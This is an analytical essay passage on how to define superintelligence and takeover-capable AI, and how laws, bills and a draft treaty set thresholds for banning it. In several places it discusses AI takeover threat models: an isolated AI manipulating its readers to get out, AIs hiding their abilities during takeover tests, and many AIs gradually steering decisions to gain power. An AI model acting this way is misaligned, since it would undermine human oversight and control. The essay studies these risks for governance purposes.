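People might keep enough influence through votes and property. Citizens who own shares in AI companies could live well without working and elect governments that protected them. People disagree about whether these rights would last once those in power no longer needed the citizens who held them. Pensioners keep their rights in many countries today, but they live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves.

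Gradual disempowerment, like the success of Patel's competing firms, wouldn't be a takeover, but it could be as hard to reverse as one. So even if no single AI gets far enough ahead to dominate, humans might not stay in charge.

Researchers were already divided about this in 2021, when Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of people who worked on AI safety and governance. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and judge how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. One scenario was a single hostile AI that quickly became capable of world domination, as in Bostrom's book. Others included a gradual loss of control to many systems, war, and deliberate misuse. The respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario was a clear favourite. We can't infer from their answers how likely a catastrophe is, and the survey predates the AI systems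 discussed above, but many specialists who worried about AI already didn't think the danger depended on one system getting far ahead of the rest.

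## Must a system be able to take over to count as a superintelligence?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence mentions only cognitive performance, so a machine could meet it and still be unable to take over the world. Some people think such a machine wouldn't count as a superintelligence. Their best argument starts from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. People would resist many large projects, such as covering a desert with solar panels. If a machine can carry out only the projects that people allow, it can't achieve a great many goals. And if people can stop it by working together, they can still beat it in at least one important contest.

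Legg and Hutter also turned their definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe, with a cap on the total reward in each. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

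The formula supports the argument less than the definition in words does, because V depends on the environment as well as the agent. In an environment where no action leads to control of the world, every agent fails to gain it, including the best possible one. The formula also compares agents that start in the same position. Suppose a machine with money and network access would take over the world 90 percent of the time, the most capable human in that position would do so 1 percent of the time, and neither could do so from a sealed room. Anyone who judged them only by the sealed room would call them equally intelligent.

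The argument does show that a superintelligence should be better than any human at taking over from the same starting position. Yudkowsky sets a higher standard for prediction, where he thinks a superintelligence's estimates should be at least as good as those of any group of humans. People could then never count on beating it by foreseeing something it had missed, though they could still beat it if they controlled its electricity.

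### Lacking intelligence or lacking opportunity

Philosophers distinguish a person's general abilities from what she can do in her present situation. A pianist locked in a room without a piano, for example, still has the general ability to play, but she can't play there. We can apply the same distinction to a machine by asking whether it could succeed if we changed its surroundings but not the machine itself.

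A superintelligence on an isolated computer might be able to take over if someone connected it to the internet. Its weights would be the same, so it would have lacked only access before.

Even if a real superintelligence would get itself out of isolation, it would be strange to say that a machine that had already solved every open problem in mathematics became a superintelligence only when its operator let it out. Developers probably couldn't keep a useful superintelligence completely isolated for long, because it could try to manipulate whoever reads its answers. Letting nobody read them would make the machine safe but useless. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of a machine playing tic-tac-toe in the real world, which might sabotage its opponent instead of settling for a draw if it badly wanted to win.

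A superintelligence that cares only about number theory and has no wish to rule may still be able to take over, so a definition that requires only the ability can include it. Definitions that mention goals have more trouble with this case. If intelligence meant success at one's own goals, a thermostat whose only goal was a steady temperature would count as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by letting the environments supply the rewards. But because their formula measures what an agent would do rather than what it could do, it gives a low score to an agent that ignores the rewards and does number theory, however good it would be at earning them.

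It might sometimes be hard to tell whether an AI is unwilling or unable to take over. For example, developers might train an AI so thoroughly against deception that it can't produce a workable plan for a coup even when someone orders it to. One test is how much retraining it would take to remove the obstacle. If a few hours were enough, the AI probably had the ability all along.

Suppose ten equally able superintelligences each try to take sole control of the world. At most one can succeed, so their chances add up to no more than 100 percent, and each has at most a 10 percent chance. If a superintelligence must have a better than even chance of taking over, none of the ten qualifies. If nine of them then broke down, the tenth might become a superintelligence, though nothing about it had changed. The ten might do better by working together, but then the group would be able to take over, rather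 than any one of them.

Some useful words do depend on surroundings in this way. Rabbits are invasive in Australia but not in Spain, though they are the same animal. "Takeover-capable" is useful for the same reason as "invasive". But ecologists also need the word "rabbit", because they couldn't ask why rabbits overran Australia if overrunning continents were part of the definition of a rabbit.

### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

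The 2026 argument about Amodei's views began when a critic said that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence. The critic defined this belief as thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would greatly increase the ability to steer the world, and that building a machine that intelligent is practical. The critic thought the achievements Amodei predicts for his "country of geniuses" were far too modest for a superintelligence.

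Others replied that nobody else makes the ability to take over part of the definition. Bostrom's definition requires only an intellect that greatly exceeds ours, and Wiktionary's requires one that surpasses a human genius. Many people who use the word also expect such a machine to transform the world, but they treat that as a prediction. By these definitions, Amodei believes in superintelligence but expects it to have less impact than the critic does.

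The AI that Amodei describes may not quite meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, but possibly only by a narrow margin, while Bostrom requires a system to be far ahead of humans in virtually every field. Amodei's AI is much more likely to qualify if we count millions of fast copies as one collective superintelligence.

The critic replied that the word was a rough label for a bundle of beliefs and offered to use a better one if somebody suggested one. The critic also conceded that the stated definition didn't clearly exclude the country of geniuses.

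We can find the factual disagreement by setting aside the word "superintelligence" and asking about each belief separately. How intelligent can machines become? How hard is the world to change, however intelligent the agent? What would the machines have access to, and would anyone hold them back? One participant guessed that Amodei and the critic differed mostly on the second question, to some extent on the third, and least on the first. If that's right, calling Amodei a disbeliever is misleading, because he expects machines to become extremely intelligent and questions only how quickly they could change things.

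The critic accepted that this was possible. Amodei might agree that machines could be vastly smarter than people but doubt that they could master advanced nanotechnology in less than a couple of decades. But he might also be imagining a much smaller gap than the critic does when he thinks of a "vastly smarter" machine, in which case they would disagree about the first question.

Evidence could eventually answer all three questions. For example, we could measure how much faster a laboratory makes discoveries as its AI improves. But no experiment could settle whether the country of geniuses counts as a superintelligence, because that depends only on how we decide to use the word. The choice still matters, because an official who hears that Amodei doesn't believe in superintelligence might conclude that he isn't worried about takeover, even though he gives his country of geniuses a fairly good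 chance of succeeding at one.

The same confusion could affect the wider debate about AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to keep control of it and overpower everyone else. The second expects humanity to lose control of it, probably leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The third expects AI to do much of the work people do now without overturning the existing political and economic order.

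Amadori and colleagues use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every field, or even all of humanity combined. With that definition, the camps disagree about what will happen. If the word instead meant an AI that could take over the world, a sceptic who said "there will be no superintelligence" might mean that AI will never surpass human minds in this way, or that it will but will be less powerful than people fear. These two predictions would need different evidence.

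### Overwhelming superintelligence

Another way to avoid the confusion is to give the most dangerous systems their own name. One suggestion is "overwhelming superintelligence", for an AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could not hope to outthink it. "Superintelligence" would then be free for weaker systems, such as an AI that is moderately better than any person at most things. Supporters expect researchers to talk about these weaker systems constantly and to want a short word for them. They also think a clumsy term is more likely to keep its meaning than a catchy one, because nobody will want to use it for anything else.

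Critics saw no reason to give up the word "superintelligence" so quickly. Until recently, hardly anyone had used it for a program that beats most people at a few specific tasks, a standard that a pocket calculator would meet. Even one supporter of a separate term agreed that "superintelligence" suggests something far beyond us, since Superman isn't just slightly stronger than the strongest human. One critic welcomed more terms for finer distinctions but didn't want to choose them in response to marketing and social media arguments. Researchers who give up a word whenever a company stretches its meaning will probably have to give up the next one too.

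Companies sometimes use the term "superintelligence" in a sense close to Bostrom's. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote for Microsoft AI that superintelligence begins when AI can go far beyond human performance.

The American government has diluted the word much more. In Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. He was already using the term, and about a week before the order, Croxton (2026), in *Super Intelligence*, described his use of it as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". Trump's explanation was that "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest", as IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

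According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in federal law, at least for now. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A program that recommends films would probably count. This strengthens the case for a separate term, at least for anyone who has to talk to American officials.

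However, "overwhelming superintelligence" has a problem that has nothing to do with marketing. It sounds like a level of intelligence, but whether an AI can overwhelm us also depends on how well we defend ourselves. Let A be the strength that an AI can bring to a conflict, H the strength that humanity could bring, and f the fraction of H that people manage to use in time. In this simple model, the AI wins if

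A > f·H.

If people use only 1 percent of their strength, the AI needs just over 1 percent of humanity's total strength to win, and if they use 10 percent, it needs just over 10 percent. A single number couldn't capture each side's strength in a real conflict, but people would still be unlikely to use everything they had, especially if they noticed the danger late or disagreed about what to do.

One participant in the debate therefore preferred the term "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger directly and doesn't imply any particular level of intelligence. They noted that individual humans have taken over large parts of the world even though they were smarter than the people around them only in limited ways.

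Another suggestion was to watch for the point at which an AI could become independent, able to get energy, repairs and new hardware without human help. How intelligent it would have to be depends on what it starts with. An AI on today's internet might earn money and order circuit boards by post. One with only the technology of the 1800s might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to run a mechanical computer. An AI that already controlled a factory could probably become independent with less intelligence.

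An AI does not have to be a superintelligence to be able to take over. An AI no more intelligent than humans could meet the condition A > f·H if it had enough copies, money or weapons, or if people defended themselves badly enough. Yudkowsky similarly thought that superintelligence was usually sufficient for a problem in AI safety to arise but rarely necessary, and he recommended naming the particular ability that causes the problem.

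An AI that people can't control is also different from one that could build an AI they can't control. People may still be able to contain the second kind, for example by keeping it away from the computers it would need to train a successor, but it's already too late to contain the first. Supporters of "overwhelming superintelligence" also worried about large numbers of moderately superintelligent AIs, none of them threatening on its own. These might remain useful for years while gradually steering decisions so that they gained more power.

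### Definitions in laws and public statements

If Anyone Builds It points out that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. In the same way, an AI could take over before anyone agreed on what to call it. But a law that bans superintelligence must define the term, because companies and courts have to know what the law forbids.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". It has more than 70,000 signatures. The call doesn't define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is a threshold of intellect. That paragraph lists economic obsolescence and threats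 to civil liberties as concerns, as well as extinction and loss of control, so someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely could still have good reasons to sign.

If superintelligence meant an AI that could take over the world, the condition about control would be much harder to meet, because scientists would have to agree that they could trust such an AI not to take over.

The American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose a different threshold in a bill they introduced in September 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It defines superintelligence by three characteristics, and an AI must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

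1. It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human performance in most cognitive tasks.
3. It may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, which would pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

An AI only as capable as a human could meet this definition, so the bill requires less intellect than Bostrom does. It also requires autonomy and a risk of losing control, but not the ability to take over.

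Developers' duties under the bill don't depend on this definition. A developer that trains a system with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to take part in a government testing programme or be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, and would prepare options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalization.

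*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the definition closest to takeover. It defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive performance so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Destroying humanity differs from taking over, since an AI could rule people without killing them, or kill everyone and then stop working when the power failed. The draft also requires superhuman thinking, so Karnofsky's population of human-level AIs might defeat humanity and still not count as a superintelligence.

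Nobody could safely run an AI to find out whether it was able to destroy humanity, and the draft treaty doesn't require anyone to. Instead, it presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. For example, it would require monitoring of any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Each H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so to reach the Senate bill's threshold, 16 of them would need

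10²⁶ / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 200 years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes a similar approach, centred on limiting the scale of training and restricting some kinds of research.

A more recent American bill, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, offers two alternative tests. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI counts as a superintelligence if it can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or if it is capable of disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The second test would cover human-level AIs that could take over, even if they failed the first.

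Someone could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the first test because they match people across a broad range of tasks, in which case the bill would ban existing products. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the test as AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields. Human-level AI is illegal if the test is "match" but may be allowed if it is "surpass". The difference matters because some reckless violations of the bill could lead to 20 years in prison.

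The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on the same day as his executive order, does not require anyone to decide whether a model is a superintelligence. Its commitments apply to companies developing frontier technology and concern internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The executive order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", which only Congress could make law.

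### What a ban would cover

Suppose a government banned every AI above one of these thresholds and nothing below it.

| System | Intellect: far better than any human at nearly everything | Autonomy: works alone for long periods towards broad goals | Takeover: could gain irreversible control of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence on an isolated computer | Banned | Depends on how its owner has set it up | Allowed, unless it could get out |
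| One of ten equally able superintelligences | Banned | Banned if it acts on its own | Probably allowed |
| Millions of human-level copies acting together | Allowed | Banned | Banned if they could succeed |
| A modest AI that runs a small business unaided for years | Allowed | Probably banned | Allowed |

An intellect threshold is the easiest of the three to test, because a developer can give a model difficult problems while it is still in the laboratory. The ban would apply before anyone had to find out what the AI could do in the outside world. But it would prohibit an isolated system that did only medical research, and miss large groups of less intelligent AIs.

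An autonomy threshold depends more on how people use a model. A company could comply by selling a model without the tools it needs to act alone, and customers could then add them. This is probably why the Senate bill includes systems that people could easily modify. An autonomy threshold could also ban systems that are independent but too weak to threaten anyone.

A takeover threshold is aimed most directly at the disaster people want to prevent, but it is the hardest to enforce. An AI that succeeds in a realistic simulation of a takeover is probably dangerous. One that fails may have been hiding its ability, or the simulation may have left out the route it would use. Suppose 10 percent of the systems that a regulator tests are takeover-capable, the test catches 80 percent of those, and it never raises a false alarm. The chance that a system that passes is nonetheless takeover-capable is

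(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 percent,

which is very high for a disaster that nobody could reverse.

A takeover threshold would also make a system's legal status depend on the rest of the world. A developer could argue that its AI is legal because its datacentre is secure. That would give companies a good reason to invest in security, but the same AI would become illegal if somebody stole a copy and ran it elsewhere. If a country improved its defences, its law would automatically permit more powerful systems, and it might then ban systems already in use if those defences decayed.

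Limits on computing power avoid these difficulties because a regulator can check them before training starts, but they don't directly measure intellect, autonomy or the ability to take over. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable systems with less computing power, so a fixed limit gradually allows more dangerous systems. The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill would pause training above 10²⁵ operations until a new department had safety rules in place, and the head of that department would adjust the figure every year. Under the draft treaty, the head of a new international agency could change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. The 2025 Senate bill is less flexible, because the energy secretary could propose a replacement for the 10²⁶ threshold but Congress would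 have to pass a resolution approving it.
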